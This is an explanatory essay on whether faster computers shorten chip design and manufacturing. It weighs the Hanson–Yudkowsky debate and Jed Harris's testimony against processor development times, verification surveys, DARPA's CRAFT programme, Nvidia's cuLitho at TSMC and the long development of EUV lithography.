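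When Yudkowsky asked for a rough estimate, Harris said he was "moderately sure" that the speed of design cycles would scale closely with computing power, if the designers and the number of acceptable bugs stayed the same. That would make design cycles hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. He thought this fitted the historical record, because design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex and much faster, which used up the extra computing power.

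Harris was much more cautious about process technology. He thought more computing would probably help there too, but he assumed it had no effect, because much of the work consists of physical experiments and he had never been a process designer. Since process technology limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel could not use its extra computing power to make bigger chips. Redesigning the same chip hundreds of times would make little commercial sense. Harris expected Intel to try more radical designs, such as chips with no central clock or with many more of their circuits working at once.

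To compare these answers, suppose the rate of progress is proportional to Cᵃ, where C is the speed of the engineers' computers and a measures the strength of the loop. If a is 0, faster computers make no difference. If a is 1, doubling their speed doubles the rate of progress.

| Answer | Effect of computers 100 times faster | Implied value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's guess | Doubling time falls from 18 months to 17 | about 0.01 |
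| Extreme answer that Yudkowsky rejected | Doubling time falls from 18 months to 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Harris on design cycles | About 100 times shorter | about 1 |
| Harris's assumption about process technology | None | 0 |

Harris and Yudkowsky were partly estimating different things. If Moore's law means the number of transistors on a chip, Harris's assumption implies that faster computers would not speed it up at all, which is even less than Yudkowsky guessed. But Yudkowsky said he was using the term loosely, for all the exponential improvements in computing. They did disagree about the speed and quality of designs, where their values of *a* differed by a factor of about 100.

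Harris's estimate for design cycles is probably much too high, because it requires nearly all of a cycle to be spent waiting for computers, leaving almost no time for human work. His assumption about process technology may be too low, since another commenter argued that better simulations had made recent manufacturing processes possible. Harris was also one person writing from memory, who gave no schedules for actual projects and said he was thinking out loud. His testimony is still better evidence than Yudkowsky's guess that chip design used a lot of computing power and that engineers wanted more.

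His most interesting argument was that design cycles had stayed the same length. *The Curve of Capability*, a later post on the same subject, proposes a general rule that designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. If so, each generation supplies just enough extra power to design the next one at the same pace, and the loop produces steady growth instead of acceleration.

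The post gives no measurements of chip design to support this, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the need for computing grew at exactly the same rate as the supply. A simpler explanation is that engineers run as many tests as their schedule allows. Design cycles could then stay constant with almost any loop strength, including one close to zero.

### Loops that do not accelerate

Hanson made the more general criticism that Yudkowsky could define "recursive" in two ways. If it meant growth that accelerates, it was an open question whether researchers working on faster chips would be recursive. If it meant a loop in which each improvement encourages the next, it was an open question whether the loop would accelerate, because some loops don't.

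Suppose, for example, that a program makes itself 20 percent faster, then uses the extra speed to find a further improvement of 4 percentage points, then another of 0.8. Each improvement is only a fifth as large as the one that helped produce it, so the total never exceeds 25 percent. In general, if each gain produces another gain k times as large, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain as long as k is less than 1. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

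Hanson had begun the debate with a story about such a loop. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a group of tools can be used to improve one another. He imagined a company, UberTool, that finds an especially good group of these tools and keeps the improvements to itself. It uses each improved tool to make the next one, until it can produce almost anything more cheaply than anyone else. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

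His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to get better at solving problems, including how to make better computer tools. Engelbart then led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. If tools that improve tools were enough to cause runaway improvement, Engelbart's team should have been an excellent candidate for it.

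But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it exceptionally productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Nineteenth-century toolmakers had similarly relied on solutions they had worked out for gunmakers and other customers.

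Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had failed but explained it differently. He argued that inventions like the mouse did not make Engelbart much better at inventing the next tool. Elsewhere in the debate, he added that a small team gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If the team produces only 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent.

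The two explanations are compatible, and both help explain the case of Intel. One company's computers affect only the hardware progress made inside that company. But Engelbart is a single example, and a team can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to the strength of a feedback loop. His failure is better evidence against a small group racing ahead of everyone else than against a feedback loop across the whole computer industry.

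Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that they should ask whether much more or much less computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether Intel is recursive. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had not explained where a small effect ended and a tremendous one began. He said a simple model could define this clearly, but he didn't see how to extend the definition to more realistic models. He also thought Yudkowsky's equations left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Later models of the hardware loop try to include them.

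### The stall in single-processor speed

Individual processors had become rapidly faster for decades, but this progress mostly stalled in the mid-2000s, and chip makers began to put several processor cores on each chip instead. This change began to provide a test of Harris's claim that Intel could not in general replace faster processors with more processors, because few people could write software that used many of them well at once. If he was right, Intel's simulations should have stopped getting much faster, and Moore's law should have slowed down.

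When another participant asked Harris whether he would predict this, he said he would not. Programmers had learned to divide many kinds of work among dozens of processors with little loss, and in many cases among hundreds, so he thought Intel could get most of the computing power it needed this way for about ten years. He expected the main drawback to be reduced flexibility, since programs written for many processors are harder to change. Major new ways of simulating chips might therefore arrive more slowly, but he could not predict which ones.

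Transistor counts kept rising after the stall. This is good evidence against one simple version of the loop, in which every new chip needs a long series of calculations that only a single fast processor can do, and the length of that series sets the pace of Moore's law. It is much weaker evidence against the loop in general, because the engineers' total computing power did not stall. Intel's demand for chip-design computing kept growing by about a third a year, and the company met it largely by adding cores and machines, so the stall was not much like giving its engineers old computers.

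Another commenter argued that parallel computing created a different problem for Harris's view. If many processors can do the work of a fast one, Intel could have bought more of them and moved ahead of Moore's law. If they can't, Moore's law should have failed when single-processor speeds stalled. Parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate to avoid both outcomes, which seemed an unlikely coincidence.

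An explanation that depends less on luck is that Intel bought only as much computing power as it needed to keep to its schedule. Chip makers plan years ahead, so they had time to prepare their software for the change. They also have reason not to buy too much early, because the same money will buy more computing power a year or two later. And buying more soon stops helping much. If engineers spend 30 percent of their time waiting for simulations, even infinitely fast computers would let them do only about 43 percent more work.

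This explanation removes the coincidence but makes it harder to believe that progress is proportional to computing power. If Intel could have halved its design time by doubling its computers, it would have had a strong reason to do so, since a chip that arrives a year early can be worth a great deal. Some long single jobs would not have run faster, but most verification work is easy to divide among machines. Intel's decision not to add more computers suggests that other things, such as engineers' time and the readiness of the next manufacturing process, were limiting its progress more.

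Transistor counts are a poor measure of the stall's effect in any case, because designers can raise them by repeating the same core. Harris had suggested that if Intel had much less computing power, it would switch to multiple cores sooner, because very large single processors would be too hard to design. Counts could therefore have kept rising even if slower simulations were making each new core harder to develop. The time each new processor took to develop would be a more direct measure.

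## Did processor development times fall, 1960s to 2026?

The most direct way to test whether faster computers shortened hardware development is to compare how long individual processors took to develop. The table below covers ten, from a scientific mainframe of the 1960s to an AI chip of 2024. The earliest microprocessors took a year or two. Since the late 1980s, major new designs have mostly taken four years or more, and development times show no sign of falling. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip has grown more than thirty-thousandfold.

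### Ten processors and their schedules

The dates and team sizes are approximate because they come from company announcements, engineers' recollections and press reports. The last column shows the number of transistors divided by the product of team size and years. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Processor | Work began | First shipped or used | Years | People | Transistors | Transistors per person-year |
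|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Data 6600 | 1960 | 1964 | 4 | 34 | 400,000 | 2,900 |
| Intel 4004 | April 1970 | March 1971 | 0.9 | about 4 | 2,300 | 600 |
| Intel 8086 | May 1976 | June 1978 | 2.1 | 16 | 29,000 | 900 |
| Acorn ARM1 | October 1983 | April 1985 | 1.5 | – | 25,000 | – |
| Intel 386 | 1982 | October 1985 | 3.5 | – | 275,000 | – |
| Intel Pentium | 1989 | March 1993 | 4 | 200 | 3.1 million | 3,900 |
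| Google TPU, first version | 2013 | 2015 | 1.25 | – | – | – |
| Cell (Sony, Toshiba and IBM) | March 2001 | November 2006 | 5.7 | 400 | 234 million | 100,000 |
| AMD Zen, first desktop chip | 2012 | March 2017 | 4.5 | see below | 4.8 billion | 4.8 million |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 2019 | early 2024 | 4.5 | 300 | 105 billion | 80 million |

The team sizes are the least reliable figures in the table. The figure for Seymour Cray's 6600 comes from a competitor. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, complained in a 1963 memo that Cray's laboratory had only 34 people, "including the janitor". The Pentium and Cell figures are closer to peak than average headcounts, so the table understates those teams' output per person. Instead of a headcount for Zen, AMD gave a total of more than two million engineering hours, or about 1,000 person-years at 2,000 hours each. The team size and starting date for Maia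 come only from press reports.

The development times also start and end at different stages. The 4004's eleven months are counted from when Federico Faggin joined Intel to turn an existing plan into a chip, to when Intel shipped the first sets to the calculator company that had ordered them. Counting from the original plan in 1969 to the public launch in November 1971 would give about two years. The 8086's time is counted from an earlier stage, when Intel began to define what the processor would do. Cell's is counted from the opening of a joint design centre to Sony's first PlayStation 3 sales, but the companies had shown working chips in early 2005, after about four years. The ARM1's ends when the first chips came back from the factory and worked. These differences could easily change an entry by a year, and the 4004 and Cell by more.

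### Where the extra productivity went

The 8086 and Maia are the furthest apart of the chips designed by known numbers of people over several years. Maia has about 3.6 million times as many transistors. That growth is the product of three changes:

growth in transistors = growth in output per person-year × growth in team size × growth in development time

3.6 million ≈ 90,000 × 19 × 2.1

The last factor is about two, so development time roughly doubled. On this measure, chip makers used all of the improvement in productivity to make larger chips. They also hired far more people and gave them more time.

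The factor of 90,000 greatly overstates how much more engineers can design. At Maia's rate, one person would need about 45 minutes to design as many transistors as the 8086 contains, but nobody can design a new processor that quickly. The factor is so large partly because most of Maia's transistors sit in memory and in copies of the same few circuits.

Repetition also explains why output per person-year grew faster over time, which might look like an accelerating feedback loop. Output grew by about 11 percent a year between the 8086 and the Pentium, about 27 percent from the Pentium to Cell, and more than 40 percent after that. Cell had eight identical small processors beside its main one, and its successors in the table repeat their cores even more. The faster growth therefore began when designers turned to copying cores. Similarly, output per person was higher for the 6600 than for the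 later 8086 because Cray's team assembled the 6600 from many copies of standard modules.

Student projects are a better indication of how quickly people can now design a simple chip. *Taping Out Three Class Chips Per Semester in Intel 16 Technology* (Revina, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at the University of California, Berkeley, in which students take chips to tape-out in 15 weeks. They use Chipyard, a collection of open-source processor designs and tools, and one of Intel's modern manufacturing processes. In the 1970s, a professional team at Intel needed about two years for the 8086, including manufacture. The comparison is loose, because the students start from finished parts and don't have to produce a sellable chip. But it fits the idea that chip makers could have shortened their projects by settling for simpler chips.

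### Whether cycle lengths stayed constant

Jed Harris, the former Intel employee in the 2008 debate, recalled that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips grew hundreds of times more complex. The table supports this only for large general-purpose designs from the Pentium onward. Until then, Intel's projects had lengthened from one year for the 4004 to two for the 8086, three and a half for the 386 and four for the Pentium. Later large designs took around four or five years, apart from Cell, whose date depends on the launch of a games console. Between the Pentium and Zen, the transistor count rose about 1,500-fold while the schedule changed by about six months, less than the uncertainty in the starting dates.

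The table gives good reason to doubt that development times fell by a large factor. It can't rule out a change of 20 or 30 percent in either direction, and it includes too few chips to establish a precise constant. It also doesn't show why the time stayed level. Faster computers might have kept the work manageable as chips grew, or managers might have set similar deadlines each time and planned chips that could meet them.

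Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that runs neural networks, is the clearest exception. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, checked, built and installed it in 15 months. They were in a hurry because Google had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. They also made the job easier by limiting the chip to one narrow kind of arithmetic, using a manufacturing process that was several years old, and putting the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers. AMD's engineers, using computers of the same period, took more than three times as long over Zen, a general-purpose processor that had to run decades of existing software. The designers' computers can't explain this difference, which is larger than any trend in the table.

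### Shipping every year when a project takes four

Customers see the release interval, the time between successive products, and it is easy to mistake this for development time. A company can ship a new chip every year even if each one takes four years, as long as it has several projects under way at once. If each project takes T years and the company releases a chip every R years, the number of projects it needs at any time is

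N = T/R

If each project takes four years, a company needs two overlapping projects to release a processor every two years, and four to release one every year. It can therefore halve the release interval without shortening any project, but it will need roughly twice as many engineers.

For about a decade until 2016, Intel updated its processors in a cycle of about two years. In the first year it moved an existing design to a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors, and in the second it introduced a new design on that process. Teams in Oregon and Israel took turns leading the new designs, so each had around four years between its own major processors. The cycle ended when new processes began to take longer than two years to develop. Intel then added more designs on the same process, which kept products coming but did not make the next process arrive any sooner.

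Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made the opposite change. It had introduced a new generation of data-centre processors about every two years, with Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and then committed to a new product every year. Its 2025 product, Blackwell Ultra, was an improved version of Blackwell. A yearly release may be a new design, a revision or a larger package of existing chips, so the schedule is weak evidence of how long any of them took to develop. Nvidia's revenue also grew enormously over this period, so it could afford more teams working in parallel. Using the yearly schedule as evidence that AI has sped up chip design would also require the projects' starting dates.

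### Late projects and failed first attempts

The longest data series on chip schedules comes from the survey that Siemens EDA runs with the Wilson Research Group. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on ordinary chips and 284 on FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Siemens EDA reports that most projects were behind schedule, and the earlier surveys give the exact share that were late.

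| Survey year | Chip projects behind schedule | First silicon successful |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 67% | – |
| 2020 | 68% | 32% |
| 2022 | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | most | 5% |

The 2012 figure comes from Siemens EDA's *Part 12*, a post about that year's results. The next two figures come from posts with the same title about the company's 2020 and 2022 surveys. The share of late projects in 2024 comes from Foster, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports the success rates for 2020 to 2024, which come from another Siemens executive.

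The share of projects that run late doesn't measure how long projects take, because a four-year project planned for three years is late and a five-year project planned for five is not. That share stayed near two thirds from 2012 to 2022, so managers were about as optimistic at the end of that decade as at the start. If they based their plans on how long the last project took, the steady share would be consistent with a steady development time, or with plans and projects that both grew longer.

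Siemens EDA noted in the 2012 post that schedules and the number of manufacturing attempts had not got worse over several years, although chips had more gates, more embedded processors and more software. Logic errors had become a less common cause of bugs, but specification changes may have become a more common one. Faster simulation does little to prevent delays from such changes, since a simulator can only check a chip against what its designers currently want.

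Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that first-silicon success stayed within a fairly stable range for roughly two decades as designs grew. The company took this to mean that engineers' ability to check designs was rising along with complexity. The latest results break the pattern. The company thinks more of the risk now comes from how hardware, software, power and security features interact, so a finished product can fail even if every block passes its own tests.

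The change in recruitment makes the size of the break uncertain, and Siemens EDA's accounts of when the change happened conflict. Its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) puts the move from industry lists to a commercial provider in 2024, but its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes drawing that year's 597 participants from industry lists. The 2026 account is probably right, because the company wrote it to explain the change. If the 2024 account is right, the fall from 14 percent to 5 percent also coincides with a change in recruitment.

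Random variation is unlikely to explain that fall. For a random sample of 320 people, a result of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The mix of companies may explain some of it. Foster writes in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. The 2026 survey also included many people who work on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to check. More beginners and harder projects would lead to more failures even if experienced teams were as good as before.

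The effect on average development time may be smaller than one would expect from the headline. If a second manufacturing attempt adds four months, a rise from 86 to 95 percent in the share of projects that need one lengthens the average project by less than two weeks. The delay would be greater if many more projects also needed a third or fourth attempt. Siemens EDA reports that the overwhelming majority of participants needed several attempts before production.

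The 2026 survey was also the first to measure the use of AI in verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants report using it beyond trials, most often to find the causes of bugs and to write tests, but only 9 percent call it broadly integrated into their work. The benefits participants name most often are better productivity and faster debugging. Across the industry, these reported benefits have not yet made projects punctual or first attempts reliable. They could still be real, since teams may be using the time saved to check harder designs, and many of the chips in the survey were probably well under way before the tools arrived.

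### DARPA's attempt to cut 130 weeks to 30

Most chip makers have tried to design a better chip on the usual schedule, but the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out to make a comparable chip in much less time. According to DARPA's programme summary, *CRAFT*, a custom chip could cost up to $100 million and take a large team more than two years. Military engineers therefore often used general-purpose chips, which were quick and cheap to adopt but wasted power. DARPA (2015) invited proposals for a three-phase programme, Circuit Realization at Faster Timescales (CRAFT), with a budget of about $30 million over a little more than three years.

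The programme targeted complex mixed-signal chips, which combine digital logic with analogue circuits that handle continuous signals such as radio waves. Kahng and colleagues describe the goal as cutting design time from 130 weeks to 30 without reducing performance at a given level of power. They set out three hypothetical steps towards it. By the end of the third, programs would predict the results of each design stage accurately enough for engineers to go through the whole process only once. Existing methods require repeated passes because engineers often discover that an earlier choice was bad only when they see the finished layout.

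CERTUS, a related university project, had an even more ambitious goal of cutting design time from about 160 weeks to 16. I-Connect007's *Accelerating Design Times for High-Performance Systems-on-Chip* reports that the 16 weeks included five for physical layout. The project's leader, Gupta, blamed the slow pace on design processes that engineers had to craft by hand for each manufacturing process. Up to half of design and verification time went on high-performance analogue parts, custom data circuits and exploring alternatives, all of which ordinary synthesis software handles badly.

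The best-known chip to come out of this work is Celerity, which has 511 processor cores. UC San Diego's *Students Complete 'Arguably Most Complex Chip Ever Created in Academia'* quotes a doctoral student who says free RISC-V processor designs let a modest team of junior graduate students make it in nine months. That is about 39 weeks, which is less than a third of CRAFT's starting point but longer than CRAFT's 30-week goal and more than twice CERTUS's 16-week goal.

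The students saved time mainly by choosing an architecture that was quick to build. *The Celerity Open-Source 511-Core RISC-V Tiered Accelerator Fabric* describes three parts. The first reuses open-source cores that can already run Linux. The second repeats a small core in an array that designers can extend to any size. The third is a neural-network accelerator, which better design software generated from a more abstract description than ordinary hardware code. None of these parts depended on the students having much faster computers than other designers.

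Celerity is good evidence that a small team can make a large digital chip quickly, but weaker evidence that CRAFT met its goal. That goal concerned mixed-signal chips at full performance, and the 130-week figure was for a different kind of project. A fair test would need two teams to design the same chip, one with the old methods and one with the new. It is also unclear whether the nine months include the wait for the factory, because the student describes fabricating the chip in that time, while the technical paper describes implementing it.

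Nvidia also used CRAFT money to develop new design methods and made a neural-network chip with them. Khailany (2019) summarises that work and recommends more abstract design languages, better libraries of ready-made parts and practices that let engineers revise a design quickly. He lists design software that runs on graphics processors and software that uses machine learning as future research. In that programme, using Nvidia's own chips to design its next ones was still mostly a plan.

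### What else kept development times level

Larger teams are the most obvious reason development times did not grow. The table implies that the Pentium took about 800 person-years. A team the size of the 8086's would have needed 50 years for that work, so even a large productivity gain from computers would not have kept the project to four years without more people.

Hiring continued long after the Pentium. SemiWiki reports from the Wilson survey that between 2014 and 2022 the number of design engineers rose by 50 percent and the number of verification engineers by 144 percent, until projects had about equal numbers of each. By these figures, teams grew by about 86 percent in eight years, or 8 percent a year. Design engineers also said they spent half their time on verification. If so, verification took up about three quarters of all engineering time, even though companies were giving engineers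 more and more computing power for it.

Adding people can't shorten every kind of work. Someone has to settle the architecture before hundreds of others can build it, and each new engineer has to coordinate with the rest. This may be one reason why two of the three fastest projects in the table, the 4004 and the ARM1, had very small core teams. But both chips were also simple, and the table can't show how much each factor shortened development.

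Reuse distorts the comparison in the other direction. The 8086's designers created nearly everything on the chip, whereas modern designers can license some blocks and adapt others from their previous product. The table's elapsed times and team sizes leave out the years of earlier work by other people. Counting that work would make modern projects look longer and their output per person lower. Reuse accounts for most of the productivity gain in the ITRS cost model, so the correction is unlikely to be small.

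Market deadlines shape a processor's schedule before engineers begin work. A games console has to arrive in time for Christmas, and a server chip has to be ready when customers replace their machines. Managers will drop features to meet these dates. Google's TPU, which the company needed urgently and gave a narrow design, was an unusually clear example. Under such deadlines, development time mostly reflects how long customers will wait, and engineers use better tools to add features rather than finish sooner.

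The table also favours projects that went well, because people write histories of successful processors. Intel began the 8086 as a stopgap while a more ambitious processor, the iAPX 432, was running late. The 432 took from 1975 to 1981 and sold poorly. Itanium, which Intel and Hewlett-Packard announced as a joint project in 1994, did not ship until 2001, years later than planned. Adding the 432 and Itanium would raise the average development time for both periods. Cancelled chips, such as Intel's Tejas in 2004, never get a shipping date. This bias makes chip development in every decade look faster than it was, but it would hide a trend only if the share of failures had changed over time. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because companies rarely publish their failures.

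## Computing in chip manufacture and the growth of research effort

Moore's law depends mainly on process technology. Microsoft's Maia 100 has about 46 million times as many transistors as Intel's 4004 but only about 70 times the silicon area, so each square millimetre holds nearly 700,000 times as many. Better design software helped engineers use the extra transistors, but manufacturers first had to learn to make them that small.

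In the 2008 debate, Jed Harris cautiously assumed that faster computers would not speed up progress in chip manufacture. Factories now need an enormous amount of computing to print chip patterns at all, but it is harder to tell whether more computing makes new manufacturing processes arrive sooner.

### Why light blurs small patterns

Chip makers print patterns with light. A machine called a scanner projects a shrunken image of a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that changes wherever enough light reaches it. Chemicals then wash away part of the resist and leave the pattern behind.

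Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow gap, an effect called diffraction. The finer the pattern on the mask, the wider the light spreads, and the lens catches only some of it. The light that misses the lens carries the finest detail, so corners come out rounded and lines come out too short. The narrowest line R that a scanner can print is

R = kλ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the process, but it can't fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure. Factories relied for many years on light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With the best lenses, which have an NA of 1.35, this gives a limit of about 36 nanometres.

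Engineers can get past this limit by splitting a dense pattern across two or more masks and printing them one after another, which adds cost and time. They can also use computational lithography, which means calculating changes to the shapes on each mask so that the blurred image comes out closer to the intended pattern. Vivek Singh of Nvidia told DCD, a data-centre news site, that even a $300 million camera "doesn't have the required resolution" without such techniques.

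### Working out the shape of a mask

The standard method is optical proximity correction (OPC). Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe how it works. A program cuts the outline of every shape on the mask into short segments, then simulates the image that the mask would print. It calculates the brightness I at each point roughly as

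I = Σ wₖ |M ∗ φₖ|²

where M describes the light leaving the mask, each φₖ is one of the ways the optics blur it, ∗ means applying that blur, and wₖ is the blur's weight in the total. A model of the resist then predicts where the printed edges will fall.

The program measures how far each printed edge is from its target and moves the matching segment to compensate. If a line prints 6 nanometres too short, and each nanometre added to the mask lengthens the printed line by 2, the program adds 3 nanometres. It also checks that the new shape doesn't leave a gap too narrow for the mask maker to produce. Each move slightly changes the light reaching neighbouring shapes, so the program has to simulate the image again and repeat the process. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used 16 rounds to produce the finished masks from which they trained an AI model. A modern chip's layout contains trillions of shapes.

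Inverse lithography searches for whatever mask would print the desired pattern best, including when the focus is slightly wrong, rather than adjusting the outlines in the original design. The resulting shapes are often smooth curves that look little like the circuit. The search typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC. According to Nvidia, researchers had described the method for two decades, but applying it accurately to a whole chip took too long.

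Inverse lithography with curved masks needed more than faster computers to reach factories. Yang and Ren (2024) explain in *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* that curved masks depend on machines that draw with many electron beams at once, and that the industry was still developing ways to check whether a mask maker could produce the curves.

Nvidia (2024) estimates that, even without inverse lithography, a typical set of masks for one chip can take 30 million hours or more of processor time. A single processor would need about 3,400 years, and 40,000 processors sharing the work perfectly would need about a month.

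### Nvidia's cuLitho and its use at TSMC

In 2023, Nvidia introduced cuLitho, software that runs these calculations on its graphics processors (GPUs). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, now uses cuLitho. Nvidia's processors therefore help make later Nvidia processors, an unusually direct example of the hardware feedback loop.

Most earlier attempts to use GPUs sped up only the image simulation, which often takes about half of the running time of optical proximity correction (OPC). By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast simulation would only double the overall speed. To make the whole job 50 times as fast, a company has to speed up at least 98 percent of the original work. Nvidia therefore also rewrote the geometric steps, such as finding nearby shapes and checking the gaps between them.

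The claimed gains vary widely. They start with Nvidia's launch announcement, as reported by TechPowerUp (2023), and the latest come from Nvidia (2026).

| Date | Claimed improvement over ordinary processors | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Up to 40 times as fast | Launch claim | TechPowerUp |
| March 2024 | 45 times for curved masks, nearly 60 for straight-edged ones | Joint tests with TSMC | Nvidia |
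| February 2026 | 34 times, or 57 with AI | Measured on 25 test layouts | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 20 to 50 percent better cost effectiveness or cycle time | Nvidia's figure for use at TSMC | Nvidia |

The February 2026 results are the best documented. Researchers from Nvidia and the Belgian research centre IMEC corrected 1.6 billion shapes with both methods. Their AI model predicted a mask close to the final one, which halved the number of correction rounds and sped up the job by a further factor of 1.7. The ordinary program still did the final correction. The comparison leaves out the time to train the model, but a factory could reuse the model for similar chips.

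The researchers then used some of the GPUs' extra speed to correct the masks for an image slightly out of focus in either direction, as well as for perfect focus. The ordinary processors had corrected them only for perfect focus. The extra calculation reduced the GPUs' speed advantage from 57 times to 24. On real wafers, the new masks worked over a focus range of 80 nanometres instead of 59, and the average error in the size of printed features fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres.

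Those improvements came from the additional correction, which ordinary processors could also have calculated, but more slowly. As in chip verification, engineers used faster computers partly to do more computation. The resulting mask should produce fewer faulty chips, a benefit that comparing running times would not show.

Nvidia's June 2026 figure for TSMC is far smaller than any of the test results. If it means that cycle time fell by half at best, TSMC's calculations became at most twice as fast for the same money. One reason for the difference is that the figure is based on the same cost of ownership, and GPU systems are expensive. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, the calculation is 57 times as fast, but the cost of correcting each layer falls only 5.7-fold. Nvidia doesn't explain the large difference that remains. TSMC may be using the GPUs for harder corrections, or may have started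 with a more efficient system.

TSMC has confirmed that it uses cuLitho, but not how much it benefits. TSMC planned to begin qualifying the software in mid-2023, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*. In Nvidia's March 2024 announcement, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was moving cuLitho into production and had seen shorter cycle times. In the June 2026 announcement, he said TSMC was using Nvidia's technology in lithography, process control, inspection and factory operations. He gave no figures on either occasion, and both statements appeared in press releases from Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest customers.

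Even the largest speedups in computing masks would shorten a single chip project only slightly. When Nvidia launched its cuLitho software, it claimed that a mask that used to take two weeks could be ready overnight. If the masks were holding up the project, that would save about 13 days, and the factory would still need two or three months to make the chips. The saving could be larger in process development because many changes to a process require new mask corrections. If engineers had to wait for ten corrections in a row, they could save more than four months.

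### Simulating transistors and controlling the factory

Engineers also simulate the transistors themselves. One program calculates what each manufacturing step does to the silicon, such as how far added atoms spread when the wafer is heated. Another calculates how much current the resulting transistor would carry at each voltage. Engineers can then try dozens of transistor shapes before making any. TSMC's Jeff Wu, whose division develops these simulations, said in an Nvidia post that GPUs would "expedite process development" by making the simulations cheaper.

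Simulations at a smaller scale calculate how electrons arrange themselves around atoms, which helps chemists choose materials. In its June 2026 announcement, Nvidia reports that its software makes these simulations 50 times as fast on average at TSMC, but not how many experiments TSMC has avoided as a result. Engineers still have to compare the simulations with measurements from real wafers, especially for new materials, where the models are least reliable.

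Inside the factory, computers help keep each step consistent. If a layer comes out slightly too thick, for example, a program can lengthen the next etching step to compensate. According to Nvidia, TSMC trains models for this kind of control on hundreds of thousands of process measurements from thousands of steps. Other programs check wafer images for defects and select which wafers each machine should process next.

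Finding the cause of a fault sooner can save development time, but better scheduling can reduce only the time that wafers spend waiting. Suppose a wafer takes 12 weeks to pass through the factory, including 4 in queues. A program that cut the waiting by a quarter would save one week.

### Wafers, materials and factories

Slow wafer processing limits how fast engineers can learn. If a complete test wafer takes three months, a team that needs each result before planning the next experiment can run only eight experiments in two years. Engineers can learn faster by giving test wafers priority, running different experiments at once, and making wafers that go through only the steps they want to test. Simulation can help them choose better experiments, but they still have to test the complete process on complete wafers.

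New materials can take years to reach production after researchers find them. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer inside a transistor was only a few atoms thick and leaked too much current. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had found a replacement for this layer and a metal to go with it. It began selling processors made with these materials in November 2007. In between, engineers had to learn to deposit the materials evenly on whole wafers and show that the transistors would last for years.

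Factories also take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2024. The factory's manufacturing process was already running in Taiwan, so the four and a half years went mostly to construction, equipment and staffing. Nvidia reports that TSMC is exploring a virtual model of a factory to test where machines should go. This could prevent expensive mistakes, but workers would still have to build the factory and install the machines.

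### The long development of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how physical development can take decades while computers improve rapidly. EUV light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, roughly a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used previously. By the formula above, a scanner with an NA of 0.33 could in principle print lines as narrow as 10 nanometres in one exposure.

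| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reports projecting an image with similar light |
| 1997 | Intel and other chip makers form a consortium with American national laboratories |
| 2001 | The consortium completes a full-size prototype |
| 2006 | The Dutch company ASML delivers two demonstration machines to research centres |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first machine for chip makers to develop processes |
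| 2018 to 2019 | Samsung and TSMC begin volume production of chips with EUV |

EUV took more than 30 years to go from first images to volume production. In the late 1990s, the consortium's members hoped to have it in factories by about the middle of the next decade, but it arrived more than ten years late. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown by a factor of about 90,000 between 1986 and 2019.

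Most of the difficulties were physical. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and after ten mirrors less than 3 percent remains. The light source therefore has to be extremely bright. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin every second. In the early 2010s, the source delivered roughly 10 watts, but mass production needed about 250, which ASML demonstrated only in 2017.

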